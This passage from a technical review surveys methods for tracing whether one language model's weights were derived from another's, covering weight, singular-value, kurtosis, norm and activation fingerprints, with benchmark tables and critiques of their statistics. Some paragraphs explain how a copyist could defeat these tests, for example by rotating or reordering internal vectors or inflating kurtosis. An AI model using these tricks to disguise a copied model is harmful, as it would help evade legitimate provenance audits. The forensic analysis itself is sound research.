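and the final score is the average of its absolute value over all the query and key matrices. If the models have different numbers of layers, AWM solves a second assignment problem to pair the layers. A whole comparison takes under 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

Setting the diagonals to zero matters for the same reason that mean-centring mattered in the Solar dispute. Every diagonal cell is a sum of squares, so it is positive in any model. Two unrelated random 4096 × 4096 matrices would score about 0.5 with the ordinary formula and about zero with the unbiased one. In Zeng and colleagues' comparison, fine-tuned models scored 356 standard deviations above the average unrelated pair with the unbiased formula, but only 18 with the ordinary one.

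### Results on 60 descendants

The benchmark has ten related pairs in each of six categories, and 90 unrelated pairs. Besides HuRef and PCS, Zeng and colleagues tested the standard-deviation profiles from the Pangu dispute and REEF, which compares activations. The table gives each method's AUC by category and, in the last column, the share of all related pairs it found at a false positive rate of 1%.

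| Method | Fine-tuning | Continued pretraining | Upcycling | Images, video or audio added | Reinforcement learning | Pruning | All | Found at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100% |
| HuRef | 1.000 | 0.879 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.866 | 0.957 | 87% |
| Standard-deviation profiles | 1.000 | 0.896 | 0.969 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.876 | 0.957 | 75% |
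| PCS | 0.958 | 0.959 | 0.791 | 0.802 | 0.984 | 0.666 | 0.860 | 43% |
| REEF | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0.508 | 0.648 | 0.963 | 0.692 | 0.778 | 30% |

Nearly every method can easily link a model to its source after ordinary fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but the methods differ after long retraining or structural changes. The most heavily retrained model in the set is Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, which Alibaba trained from Qwen2.5 7B on another 5.5 trillion tokens. HuRef's score for this pair was 0.57 standard deviations from its average for unrelated pairs, so HuRef could not distinguish the pair from unrelated models. AWM's score was 135 standard deviations from its average. For Qwen2.5-Math 7B, which was trained on another trillion tokens, the distances were 0.28 for HuRef and 178 for AWM.

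AWM's weakest result was for the pruned Llama 3 1B model, at 12 standard deviations, followed by the 3B model at 106. One standard deviation is about 0.28 percentage points of similarity, so Qwen2.5-Coder's similarity score was about 38%, the 3B model's about 30% and the 1B model's only about 4%. The highest score for an unrelated pair was 1.5%.

Pruning alone probably doesn't explain the low score. Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B, which its developers pruned from Llama 2 7B, scored 297 standard deviations from the average for unrelated models. Much longer training after pruning is a likelier cause. Zhu and colleagues also had trouble with Llama 3.2 1B in their robust test, but the test linked 13 of its 16 layers to Llama 3.1 8B, which is more convincing than an average similarity of 4%.

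### What 90 unrelated pairs can establish

If a test finds no false positives among 90 unrelated pairs, the true rate could still be as high as 3.3% at 95% confidence, although Zeng and colleagues describe the risk as near zero. Even the 3.3% limit assumes that the pairs are independent.

The pairs overlap, so they are not independent trials. They come from only 20 models, ten with about 7 billion parameters and ten with about 13 billion, and include every possible pair within each group. One model with unusual weights would therefore affect nine pairs. At most ten pairs can be chosen without repeating a model, and zero errors in ten trials is compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. The real uncertainty lies somewhere between this limit and the lower one calculated by treating every pair as independent.

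Some of the related pairs also overlap. Three upcycled versions of Llama 2 each appear twice, before and after instruction tuning, with scores identical to two decimal places, so six of the ten upcycling results are effectively three.

AWM also separates related from unrelated models by a wide margin, which an error count doesn't show. Most descendants of Llama 2 7B score above 99%, while the original Llama 7B, an unrelated model from the same company, scores 0.81%. OpenLLaMA, a deliberate reproduction of Llama's design, scores 0.71%. A weak method could mistake either of these two models for a descendant. It is hard to see how an independent model could reach 97%.

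A score of 4% is less conclusive than its distance from the unrelated average, 12 standard deviations, suggests. That distance would translate into a probability only if the scores of unrelated pairs followed a bell curve, and they evidently don't. The highest unrelated score, 1.5%, is about four standard deviations above the average, and on a bell curve the chance of finding even one such pair among 90 would be about 0.3%. A 4% score is therefore good evidence in the case of Llama 3 1B, whose origin Meta has documented, but it would be a poor basis for accusing a developer who denied the link.

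The permutation test can't give a p-value here either, because AWM's first step undoes any reordering, so every reordered copy would get the same score as the original. The only way to estimate AWM's false positive rate is to test it on more independently trained models.

### Singular values

A matrix stretches space by different amounts along different perpendicular directions, and these amounts are its singular values. Reordering, sign flips and rotations change the directions but not the amounts. In the two-entry example, the product's singular values are about 3.30 and 0.30, and neither the swap nor the sign flip changes them. Zhang and Zheng also cite Weyl's inequality, which limits how much retraining can change singular values. If training adds $\Delta M$ to a matrix $M$, no singular value can change by more than the largest singular value of $\Delta M$.

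*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces GhostSpec, which compares the singular values of two products in each layer, one of the query and key matrices and one of the value and output matrices. It keeps the largest singular values, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and averages the squared differences between the two models. If the models differ in depth, it matches up their layers in the way that minimizes the total difference, including a penalty for each skipped layer. Wang and colleagues tested the method on a copy of Llama 2 7B Chat that they had disguised by rescaling and reordering its weights. The copy's similarity to the original was 0.26 when measured from the separate matrices' singular values and 0.98 when measured from those of the products.

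SELF, Zhang and Zheng's method, uses the 256 largest singular values of similar products in the first eight layers. It also uses eigenvalues, which don't change under any invertible transformation inside a head. A small neural network turns these numbers into a score. For Llama 2 7B, known descendants scored above 0.96 and ten unrelated models scored below 0.3. Three of those ten were also among the network's training examples, so only seven tested it on unrelated models outside its training set.

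Two methods compress the weights much further. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reduces each matrix to one number, describing how quickly its largest singular values fall off, and compares how that number rises and falls from layer to layer in each model. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses only the gate matrices. It measures how evenly each matrix stretches its inputs in different directions, averages the results within eight groups of layers, and takes the squared correlation between the two models' sets of eight averages.

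Such summaries are easy to store and compare, but they discard the directions, which contain most of the evidence of descent. Two independent models can stretch space by similar amounts in different directions, especially if their developers used similar training settings.

The results from He and colleagues also show that a small benchmark can overstate a method's accuracy. On 29 pairs, their method had an AUC of 1.0 and found every related pair at a 1% false positive rate. On 120 pairs, with the same settings, the AUC was 0.978 and the method found only 43% of related pairs at that rate. Keeping 64 singular values per matrix instead of 128 raised the share found to 83%, but they compared these settings on the same 120 pairs, so that result may be too optimistic.

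With 64 singular values and a threshold of 0.9, the method wrongly linked four of 90 unrelated pairs (4.4%). If the eight numbers were independent random draws, a squared correlation above 0.9 would occur in about one in 3,000 pairs. The excess presumably comes from trends with depth that many models share, which also affected the standard-deviation profiles.

### Tests on deliberately altered models

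Most of these methods pass the tests their developers set, but some of the tests are easy. Zeng and colleagues applied reordering, sign flips, scaling and rotations to five models, and AWM gave a similarity of 100% in all 20 cases. The algebra guarantees this result, so the experiment mainly checks the code. For the same reason, a copyist gains nothing more by reordering a heavily retrained model. But these tests don't cover rotations of the vectors passed between blocks. AWM's alignment step can correct only reorderings and sign flips, so such a rotation would probably defeat it unless the auditor first estimated the rotation from the shared tokens.

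Wang and colleagues reordered only the hidden units of the feed-forward layers. GhostSpec doesn't use those layers, so it could hardly have failed this test. Their rescaling of the attention matrices was more informative. Thakur and Khoury shuffled the hidden units of four instruction-tuned models and found that the ordinary weight cosine lost more than 93% of its signal. Their own score, which multiplies matrices together so that the order of the units doesn't matter, changed by less than one part in ten million. *FNF* (2026) reports that its fingerprint also survived reordering followed by rescaling on four models.

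A copyist might also accept slightly worse outputs in exchange for a better disguise. Zhang and Zheng fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to change its fingerprint, and SELF's score stayed high even after the model's performance deteriorated badly. Wang and colleagues report a similar result for GhostSpec on a 1-billion-parameter model.

He and colleagues found their own method easier to disturb. They changed the four strongest directions of each gate matrix in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 2% of the matrix's overall size. This lowered the model's similarity to the base model to 0.65, while random noise of the same size had almost no effect. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 12%. A milder change lowered the similarity to 0.89, just below the 0.9 threshold, and raised perplexity by only 3%. Tests with random noise are therefore a poor guide to how well the method would withstand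 a copyist who knows which test the auditor will use.

### Reruns by other teams

Results from other teams are less tidy than the original benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues reran GhostSpec with Llama 2 7B as the reference model, and compared it with their own method:

| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Relationship | GhostSpec | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | descendant | 0.99 | 0.99 |
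| Chinese-LLaMA-2 7B | descendant | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Copy with 50% of weights pruned | descendant | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Llama 7B | unrelated | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | unrelated | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | unrelated | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Mistral 7B | unrelated | 0.00 | 0.77 |

Neither method has a threshold that separates true descendants from other models, because the original Llama 7B scores higher than some true descendants. Wang and colleagues had reported an F1 score of 0.987 (a measure that combines precision and recall) for GhostSpec on 63 pairs. But they chose the threshold that gave the best result on those same pairs, which included neither Llama 7B nor OpenLLaMA.

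HuRef did better in one rerun than in Zeng and colleagues' benchmark, where it showed almost no signal for the Coder and Math descendants of Qwen2.5 7B. When He and colleagues tested an adapted version on their 29 pairs, which include Qwen2.5 7B with each of those descendants, it ranked every related pair above every unrelated one. The adaptation may explain the difference, and the test was easy because it had only 14 unrelated pairs, but HuRef's failure on Qwen2.5-Coder is less certain than the original figures suggest.

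Neither team reran AWM. Zhang and colleagues discuss it but leave it out of their comparison because, they say, matching the matrices of every pair of models takes too long in a large collection. AWM's perfect score therefore still depends on a single benchmark. A useful replication would include many more independent models, especially ones that share a developer or training recipe, and apply general rotations to heavily retrained copies.

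Both singular-value teams also examined Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE. Using GhostSpec, Wang and colleagues found it most similar to Qwen2.5 14B and a fine-tuned version of that model, which they call a potential connection that needs further evidence. Zhang and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.91 with Qwen2.5 14B, compared with 0.30 for Qwen1.5 14B and 0.04 for Llama 2 13B, and they state without qualification that Pangu was derived from Qwen. That conclusion calls for caution, because their measure also gives 0.92 for Llama 7B and Llama 2 7B, which Meta trained separately. The scores still add to the suspicion because they ignore the overall scale of the weights, so they don't simply repeat the earlier comparison of standard deviations. AWM could provide a finer comparison of the attention matrices, but Zeng and colleagues didn't include Pangu in their benchmark.

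## Working out which model is the parent

Comparing two models' weights can show that they are related without showing which is the parent. Knowing the parent matters when two developers accuse each other of copying. Researchers record descent in a lineage graph, where an arrow runs from each parent to every model built directly from it. Distances between weights are fairly good at finding the links in this graph, but the direction of the arrows is much harder to establish. The statistics that reveal it in some model families fail in others.

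### Links without arrows

Take a base model P and three descendants. One developer fine-tunes P into A, which moves its weights by a distance of 1. Another fine-tunes P into B, a distance of 2. A third fine-tunes A into C, a further distance of 1. If all three movements are at right angles, Pythagoras's theorem gives the distance between every pair:

| | P | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
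| A | 1 | 0 | √5 ≈ 2.24 | 1 |
| B | 2 | √5 ≈ 2.24 | 0 | √6 ≈ 2.45 |
| C | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 1 | √6 ≈ 2.45 | 0 |

The shortest spanning tree joins all the models without loops and with the smallest total length. Here it consists of P–A, A–C and P–B, which are the three parent–child pairs, and its total length is 4. The method works because the squared distance between two models is the sum of the squared movements along the path joining them. Two models that are not parent and child are therefore farther apart than any single step on the path between them, so the shortest tree never links them directly.

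The distances do not show which model in each linked pair is the parent. They would be the same if C were the base model and A were built from it, P from A, and B from P. Any of the four models could be the base model.

They also fail to reveal a missing ancestor. If nobody had published P, the shortest tree would link A to C and A to B, as if one developer had made B from A or A from B. The three remaining distances would be the same if someone really had made B by fine-tuning A, moving its weights by √5 at right angles to C's movement.

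Siblings fine-tuned on the same data tend to move in the same direction, so real movements are not always at right angles. If two siblings have each moved a distance of 1 from their parent and the cosine between their movements is $c$, they are $\sqrt{2-2c}$ apart. When $c$ is above 0.5, they are closer to each other than to their parent, and the tree wrongly links them as parent and child.

### Direction from extreme weights

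To orient the links, an auditor needs some quantity that changes in a known direction during training. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, use kurtosis, which measures how much of a set's spread comes from a few extreme values:

$$k = \frac{E[(w-\mu)^4]}{\left(E[(w-\mu)^2]\right)^2},$$

where $w$ is a weight and $\mu$ is the average weight in the layer. Four weights of −1 and four of 1 have a kurtosis of 1. Six zeros, one −2 and one 2 have the same variance but a kurtosis of 4.

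In their experiments, kurtosis rose almost steadily during general training and fell during specialised fine-tuning. They suggest that a large and varied dataset pushes weights towards more diverse values, while a narrow task needs less diversity. They also tried variance, skewness and entropy, but none changed as consistently across models.

Their method first groups the models into separate trees by distance. Within each group, it gives every possible arrow from model $i$ to model $j$ a cost,

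$$M_{ij} = D_{ij} + \lambda\,(K_{ij} \oplus T_{ij}).$$

$D_{ij}$ is the distance between models $i$ and $j$. $K_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ has lower kurtosis than $j$, and $T_{ij}$ is 1 if the training was general rather than specialised. $\oplus$ gives 1 when the two values differ, so an arrow that contradicts the expected change in kurtosis gets a penalty of $\lambda$, set at 0.3 times the average distance. A standard algorithm then finds the directed spanning tree with the smallest sum of distances and penalties.

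In the four-model example, $\lambda$ is about 0.4. If each fine-tuning lowered the kurtosis, the true tree has a total edge weight of 4 and the same tree with A as its root has about 4.4. The algorithm picks the tree with the lower total, so it correctly makes P the root. But if A's kurtosis happened to be slightly higher than P's, the totals would swap and A would become the root, so one wrong comparison near the top of a tree can reverse its most important arrow.

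Models fine-tuned with LoRA adapters need a different distance measure. An adapter of rank 16 changes each weight matrix in at most 16 independent directions, so the matrices of two siblings with such adapters can differ in up to 32. Horwitz and colleagues count these directions instead of measuring the size of the difference. When they used ordinary distance on LoRA models with varied ranks, accuracy dropped from 100% to 78%.

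They tested the method on more than 500 image models, most of them vision transformers, and counted a link as correct only if its direction was also right:

| Collection | Models | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, varied ranks | 105 | 100% |
| LoRA, one rank | 105 | 96% |
| Full fine-tuning | 105 | 94% |
| LoRA and full fine-tuning mixed | 105 | 83% or 90% |
| Five generations from one root | 121 | 79% |

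The paper's table gives 83% for the mixed collection, but its text gives 90%. In the fully fine-tuned collection, the method linked the right models but sometimes mistook the child for the parent. Pruning 90% of the weights lowered accuracy on a similar collection only from 89% to 85%.

Horwitz and colleagues gave the algorithm considerable help in these tests by telling it how many separate trees there were and whether each model's training was general or specialised. The algorithm needs the correct training type because the opposite label reverses how it reads every kurtosis comparison, and so which model it identifies as the parent. For five published versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, they labelled the later versions as more general models. With that label, the algorithm got every link right except one, making version 1.4 a child of version 1.3 when the two are siblings.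 It is not obvious which label suits a heavily retrained model like CodeLlama.

A copyist could also change the kurtosis on purpose. In a feed-forward layer, multiplying one row of $U$ by 10 and dividing the matching column of $D$ by 10 leaves the model's output unchanged but creates extreme weights. The copy could then have higher kurtosis than the original and be mistaken for the parent. Kurtosis is therefore more useful for cataloguing honestly published models than for settling a dispute.

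### Direction from the size of the weights

*Neural Phylogeny* (Yu and Wang, 2025) identifies the parent by comparing the models' norms, the overall lengths of their weight vectors. Its mathematical analysis of very wide networks implies that the norm grows throughout training, including fine-tuning, unless the training procedure strongly penalises large weights. The model with the smaller norm should then be the parent, and the method doesn't require classifying the type of training.

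Yu and Wang checked this on 366 Stable Diffusion models and 95 Llama models from Hugging Face. Using the norm, they correctly identified the parent in 95% to 97% of Stable Diffusion pairs and 88.6% of Llama 2 pairs, but in only 58.0% of Llama 3 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures may be somewhat too high, because they used a tenth of the models to choose which weights to include.

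To recover a whole graph, one method groups models by distance and chooses the model with the smallest norm in each group as the parent. One version averaged 49% accuracy on the Llama models, with a best result of 98% and a standard deviation of 48 points, so some runs evidently found nearly every relation and others almost none.

Yu and Wang had more success with a trained detector, a neural network that receives the weights of two models and predicts whether one is the parent of the other. On Llama 3, it always recognised whether two models were related, and it correctly identified the parent in 80% of related pairs. But in their main experiments they split the child models between training and testing, so the same parents could appear in both. If they did the same for Llama, the detector may have learned to recognise particular base models, which would not help with unfamiliar ones.

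Accuracy also fell with distance in the family tree. For small image classifiers, the detector scored 88% on parents and children in the first two generations, but 74% when three rounds of fine-tuning separated the models.

### Choosing from a list of possible parents

An auditor sometimes knows the direction already. If a startup releases a model this year and the candidates are base models from last year, the remaining task is to choose among them. Yu and Wang (2024), in *Neural Lineage*, do this by predicting what fine-tuning would have done to each candidate. For a candidate parent $f_p$ with weights $\theta_p$ and a child with weights $\theta_c$, they compute

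$$\bar f_p(x) = f_p(x) + \nabla_{\theta_p} f_p(x)\,(\theta_c-\theta_p).$$

One method predicts the child's output on input $x$ by taking the candidate's output and adding the change expected if outputs changed linearly with the weights. The candidate whose prediction is closest to the child's real output is the likely parent.

Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and outputs $w^2$. The child has $w = 3.1$, so it outputs 9.61. A candidate with $w = 3$ outputs 9 and has a slope of 6, so a straight-line prediction of the child's output is 9 + 6 × 0.1 = 9.6. A candidate with $w = -2$ outputs 4 and has a slope of −4, so the prediction is 4 − 4 × 5.1 = −16.4. The prediction is accurate when the candidate is a parent with a weight close to the child's, but not when it is an unrelated model with a distant weight.

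A trained version of the method correctly identified every parent, grandparent and great-grandparent in a demonstration with 300 networks. Yu and Wang also built a hybrid image model from layers of several published models and fine-tuned it. The detector traced every layer to its source.

The method needs examples of the child's fine-tuning data, which an accused developer is unlikely to hand over. It also turns the candidates' scores into probabilities that add up to 1 and picks the highest, so it always selects one of the candidates, even when the true parent isn't among them.

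### Checking the fine-tuning trajectory

The owner of an alleged parent may have evidence that nobody else has, such as the model's random starting weights. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, a paper for the USENIX Security conference, use those weights to build a third network, the evolution model:

$$\theta_\Delta = \theta_0 + \theta_P - \theta_C.$$

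Here $\theta_0$ is the parent's initial weights, and $\theta_P$ and $\theta_C$ are the final weights of the parent and child. The evolution model is the parent's initial weights minus the change from fine-tuning. The idea is that the child keeps part of what the parent learned and the evolution model captures what fine-tuning altered, so together they should account for the parent's behaviour.

For language models, Shang and colleagues put 300 prompts to all three networks and collect five answers to each. They use the parent model to convert the answers into vectors. A small trained network combines the child's vector with the evolution model's, and the final score is the cosine between this combination and the parent's vector. They train the system on pairs of models whose relationship they know.

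For one type of image classifier, the scores fell with each generation:

| Relation to the child | Most common scores |
|---|---|
| Parent | 0.83–0.88 |
| Grandparent | 0.54–0.57 |
| Great-grandparent | 0.39–0.45 |
| Unrelated | 0.00–0.20 |

An auditor can therefore set one threshold for any relationship and a higher one for direct parenthood, although the best values vary with the architecture. On models descended from Llama 3.1 8B, Shang and colleagues report a true positive rate of 97% and a false positive rate of 2%. When they ran Yu and Wang's phylogeny method on the same models, it found 80% of the true relationships but wrongly linked 33% of the unrelated pairs.

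The method separated direct parents from other Llama 3 relatives with an AUC of 0.977. For the Llama models, Shang and colleagues used siblings in place of grandparents, reasoning that both are two rounds of fine-tuning from the child, so the result doesn't show whether the score can distinguish an ancestor from a sibling. They also didn't test the method with the child presented as the parent. Because Meta has not released Llama's random initial weights, they used the finished Llama 3.1 8B as the starting point and its fine-tuned versions as the parents. The language-model results therefore cover short fine-tuning steps within the Llama family, not descent from a model whose random initial weights are known.

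The mathematical argument is weaker than the results. Shang and colleagues offer a proof that only a true descendant can satisfy their consistency condition, but they assume that the weight difference between unrelated models cannot produce that consistency, which is what they need to prove. The condition is also a simple sum, while the working system uses a trained network to combine the vectors. When they replaced that network with plain addition, the true positive rate for one family of classifiers dropped from 99% to 43%.

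Heavy pruning also weakens the test, especially for language models and image generators. Fine-tuning a stolen language model on an unrelated model's answers to the test prompts has the same effect, but an auditor can get around this by choosing new prompts.

### Models with several parents

A tree gives every model at most one parent, so it cannot represent a merged model. Suppose someone averages A and B from the example to make M. By Pythagoras's theorem, M is √5/2, or about 1.12, from each of A, B and P. The shortest tree now drops the true link between P and B, which has length 2, and connects them through M. With P as the root, M appears to be the parent of B, when B is actually one of M's two parents.

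Horwitz and colleagues tried a simple way to find both parents of a model made by averaging two others. They averaged each pair of three unrelated image models, then fine-tuned five copies of each original and each average. They compared the copies of the averages with the typical weights of each original's copies. In every case, the two originals with the highest cosine similarities were the true parents. For the average of the ImageNet and DINO models, the similarities were 0.976 with ImageNet, 0.192 with DINO and −0.001 with MAE, which was not in the average.

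These cosines don't measure how much each parent contributed, since the merge used ImageNet and DINO equally. For two parents at right angles, with weight vectors $u$ and $v$, the cosine between their average and $u$ is

$$\frac{\lVert u\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert u\rVert^2+\lVert v\rVert^2}},$$

so the parent with the longer weight vector dominates. The reported cosines imply that ImageNet's vector was about five times as long as DINO's. To estimate the proportions in a case like Rio's, an auditor should find the weighted sum of the candidate parents that best reproduces the suspect's weights. The experiment was also easy because the parents were unrelated. Developers usually merge models that share a base, and those are already very similar to one another.

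Other models inherit only a small part of their weights. Upstage, which was cleared in January of copying GLM, later released Solar Open 2, a model with 250 billion parameters. According to its model card, the developers carried over only the 2.3% of weights that survived a change of architecture from Solar Open 1, initialized the rest randomly, and trained the model on about 12 trillion tokens. Solar Open 2 does descend from Solar Open 1, but an arrow between them would look the same as the arrow from Llama 2 to Vicuna, which inherited the whole model.

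Horwitz and colleagues' method would miss this link because it assumes that models with different architectures belong to different trees. It would also miss the link between Llama 3.1 8B and the pruned Llama 3.2 3B, which Zhu and colleagues traced layer by layer. A useful lineage graph must allow several arrows into one model and label each arrow with the operation and the parts of the model it affected.

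### Nemotron models built on Qwen

Such a graph will often cross company and national borders. For example, Chang and colleagues list 46 of NVIDIA's Nemotron models in the catalogue of Cisco's partner VAIL. NVIDIA built 27 of them on Alibaba's Qwen weights, nine on Meta's Llama and ten on its own.

The Cisco toolkit's scores had roughly followed these groups. VAIL's method uses different evidence, a numerical summary of how a model's outputs respond to fixed input tokens. For each Nemotron model, the researchers looked at the 100 most similar models among the 1,159 in the catalogue, 14.9% of which are Qwen models. On average, Qwen models made up 28.1% of those 100 for the Nemotron models built on Qwen, 20.4% for those built on NVIDIA's own weights and 3.9% for those built on Llama. When the researchers shuffled the group labels 100,000 times, only about one shuffle produced an ordering this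 strong. That somewhat overstates the evidence, because many of the models belong to the same series and aren't independent.

Qwen's share for individual models ranged from 0% to 54% for those built on Qwen and from 1% to 38% for those built on NVIDIA's own weights. NVIDIA has also used Qwen models to generate synthetic training data, which might explain why its own models resemble Qwen in behaviour, though Chang and colleagues couldn't separate this from other explanations. They relied entirely on NVIDIA's documentation to establish which model was the parent. This is reasonable when a publisher names the parent, but many don't.

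### Mapping the public models

Horwitz and colleagues analysed more than 800,000 model cards, the description pages on Hugging Face, to measure how much publishers disclose. About 36% of the models had no card. The researchers used Llama 3 to read the rest and estimated that roughly 60% of all the models had either no card or one with no useful information about a parent. The remaining cards often listed only the original base model, not the steps in between. From a manual check of 500 cards, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones listed the immediate parent, which would be about a fifth of all the models.

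These figures date from 2024, and Hugging Face now hosts more than three times as many models. They also don't show how often a named parent is wrong, because the researchers had no independent record to check the cards against. A card that names the wrong parent may do more harm than an empty one, since lineage detectors trained on model cards will learn the same mistake.

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) proposes a single graph of all public models, their properties and the weight changes that connect them. Methods that analyze a model's weights would fill in what publishers leave undocumented. The paper describes the atlas as a community effort, and no existing method has come close to covering all public models.

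Errors may be a bigger problem than computing the distances. In a simulation with 10,000 vision transformers, Horwitz and colleagues computed every pairwise distance in 35 seconds on a graphics processor. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so comparing three million such models would take about 36 days. Large language models would take much longer, and someone would have to download and store them all. But three million models form about 4.5 trillion pairs, so even a false positive rate of one in a million would produce about 4.5 million false links.

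Sorting models into families first would greatly reduce the number of comparisons. *TensorGuard* (Wu, Zhao and Wang, 2025) does this with gradients, which measure how sensitive a network's result is to small changes. It makes small random changes to a model's input, records statistics of the gradients in each layer, and uses these statistics as the model's fingerprint. It then groups the fingerprints with K-means, an algorithm that assigns each model to the nearest centre and moves the centres until the groups stop changing. The starting centres come from known base models.

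K-means clustering put 94% of 58 models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families in the right family. That would be a useful first step, but a family label doesn't identify the parent. K-means also assigns every model to a group, so a model trained from scratch by a new developer would end up in one of the five families unless the auditor set a maximum distance for membership.

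## Identifying a model from its activations or its answers

Companies that offer chatbots online usually keep the models' weights private, so outsiders have to judge a model's origin from its behaviour. Behaviour is weaker evidence than weights, because separately developed models can give similar answers if they were trained on the same text. An auditor who can run the model and record its internal activations has the most evidence. Some services return probabilities with their answers, but many return only text.

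### Comparing activations

Activations are the vectors a model computes while it processes an input. An auditor who can record them can usually read the weights too, but activations are still useful when two models have weight matrices of different shapes, or when a developer lets the auditor run a model but not copy it.

*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) feeds the same 200 statements to two models and records the activations of one layer in each. Row $i$ of the matrix $X$ holds the first model's activations for statement $i$, and $Y$ holds the second model's activations in the same way. REEF compares the tables $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, much as AWM does for weight matrices. Each table has 200 rows and 200 columns, however wide the models are, and cell $(i,j)$ measures how similarly a model represents statements $i$ and $j$. REEF subtracts the row and column averages from both tables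 and takes the cosine between them, which is the ordinary form of the centred kernel alignment (CKA) that AWM uses.

If each model produced only one number per statement, CKA would be the squared correlation between the two lists. For three statements, activations of (−1, 0, 1) and (2, 0, −2) would score 1, while (−1, 0, 1) and (1, −2, 1) would score 0. A copyist who rotates the vectors between blocks would probably defeat AWM but would not change REEF's result, because the tables stay the same.

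At layer 18, descendants of Llama 2 7B had similarity scores of about 0.997 with it, while unrelated models scored about 0.22. Llemma scored 0.996 despite its long retraining. The scores stabilized after 200 to 300 statements. The gap between related and unrelated models was about 0.8 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with true and false answers, but about 0.5 on ToxiGen, a set of statements for testing hate-speech detection.

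One of REEF's results implies that unrelated models can score much higher than 0.22. FuseLLM 7B's developers combined the output distributions of Llama 2, OpenLLaMA and MPT instead of their weights. FuseLLM scored 0.9996 with Llama 2 and 0.67 with OpenLLaMA, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues count both as correct identifications. But CKA is a cosine, so two models with nearly identical tables must have nearly the same score with any third model. If all these comparisons used the same layer and statements, Llama 2 must score between 0.65 and 0.69 with OpenLLaMA, which was trained from scratch. This fits REEF's poor result on AWM's benchmark.

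REEF is also better at finding a model's relatives than at identifying its parent. *Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, 2026), by a different team from AWM's, reran REEF on 22 models with documented parents. REEF ranked the true parent first for 15 and among the top three for 21.

### Refusal vectors

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, use the difference between a model's activations on harmful requests, which it should refuse, and on harmless ones. At each layer $\ell$ they average the activations at the last token over each set of prompts and compute

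$$r_\ell=\frac{\mu_\ell^{\text{harmful}}-\mu_\ell^{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert\mu_\ell^{\text{harmful}}-\mu_\ell^{\text{harmless}}\rVert}.$$

They then averaged these vectors over the middle 90% of the layers and compared two models by the cosine similarity of the resulting vectors. They used about 10,000 prompts, although 500 gave almost the same vector.

The method put all 76 descendants of six model families in the right family. Quantized copies had cosine similarities of 0.97 to 0.99 with their parents, fine-tuned models 0.68 to 0.93, and merged models 0.67 to 0.79. Two models that developers had altered to stop them refusing scored 0.47 and 0.50. A pruned Llama 3.1 8B scored about 0.3 with other descendants of the same base. DeepSeek's R1 distillation of that base scored 0.53 to 0.63 with the unpruned descendants. Xu and Sheng attribute the distilled model's low scores to distillation,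 which they say does not preserve the original parameters. But DeepSeek fine-tuned the model from Llama's weights, so heavy retraining is a likelier cause.

Eight independently trained models all had cosines within about 0.03 of zero, which is about the spread that random vectors of 4,096 entries would give. Entry 5 of one model's vectors has no connection with entry 5 of another's, so the cosine would be near zero even if both models refused exactly the same requests. Someone who copied a model could therefore erase the fingerprint, without changing any answer, by reordering the entries of the vectors that pass between blocks. An auditor would have to undo the reordering before comparing the models, as AWM does.

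### Similarity that comes from shared data

*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) measures how much of the similarity between models comes from training on the same text. It gives each model 250 short prompts, such as "The capital of France is", and takes the activations from near the end of the network. Multiplying these by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token, and TokenPrint keeps the 20 tokens with the highest scores. For each prompt, it then divides the number of tokens on both models' lists by the number on at least one of them. The lists {Paris, the, a} and {Paris, the, located} share two of their four distinct tokens, so their overlap is 0.5.

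| Relationship | Pairs | Average overlap | After subtracting overlap on mismatched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Same group of models, different sizes | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Unrelated, as far as anyone has documented | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

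The models in the first row are Pythia models of different sizes, which their developers trained separately on the same data. They share no weights, yet they resemble each other more than the fine-tuned models resemble their own base models. An auditor who treated the highest overlap as proof that one model was built from another would therefore accuse the wrong developer.

The ranking of the top two rows is uncertain. Each row has only three pairs, and the lead shrinks to 0.35 against 0.33 after subtracting the overlap between answers to different prompts to correct for vocabulary. The fine-tuned models are also DeepSeek's R1 distillations, which were retrained unusually heavily. The ordinary instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 32B had an overlap of 0.81 with its base. So models trained on the same data can look like heavily retrained descendants, but not like lightly tuned ones.

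Other comparisons support the explanation that shared training data causes the resemblance. Cerebras-GPT comes from a different organisation from Pythia and has a different tokenizer, but both were trained on the Pile, a collection of text. Its corrected overlap with Pythia at the final output was 0.35, compared with 0.15 for unrelated models. RWKV, which was also trained on the Pile but is not a transformer, reached 0.43. The similarity also appears early in training, before the models have learned many facts. After 0.7% of training, two Pythia models had a corrected overlap of 0.25, although the right answer was among the top 20 tokens for only 2% of the factual prompts.

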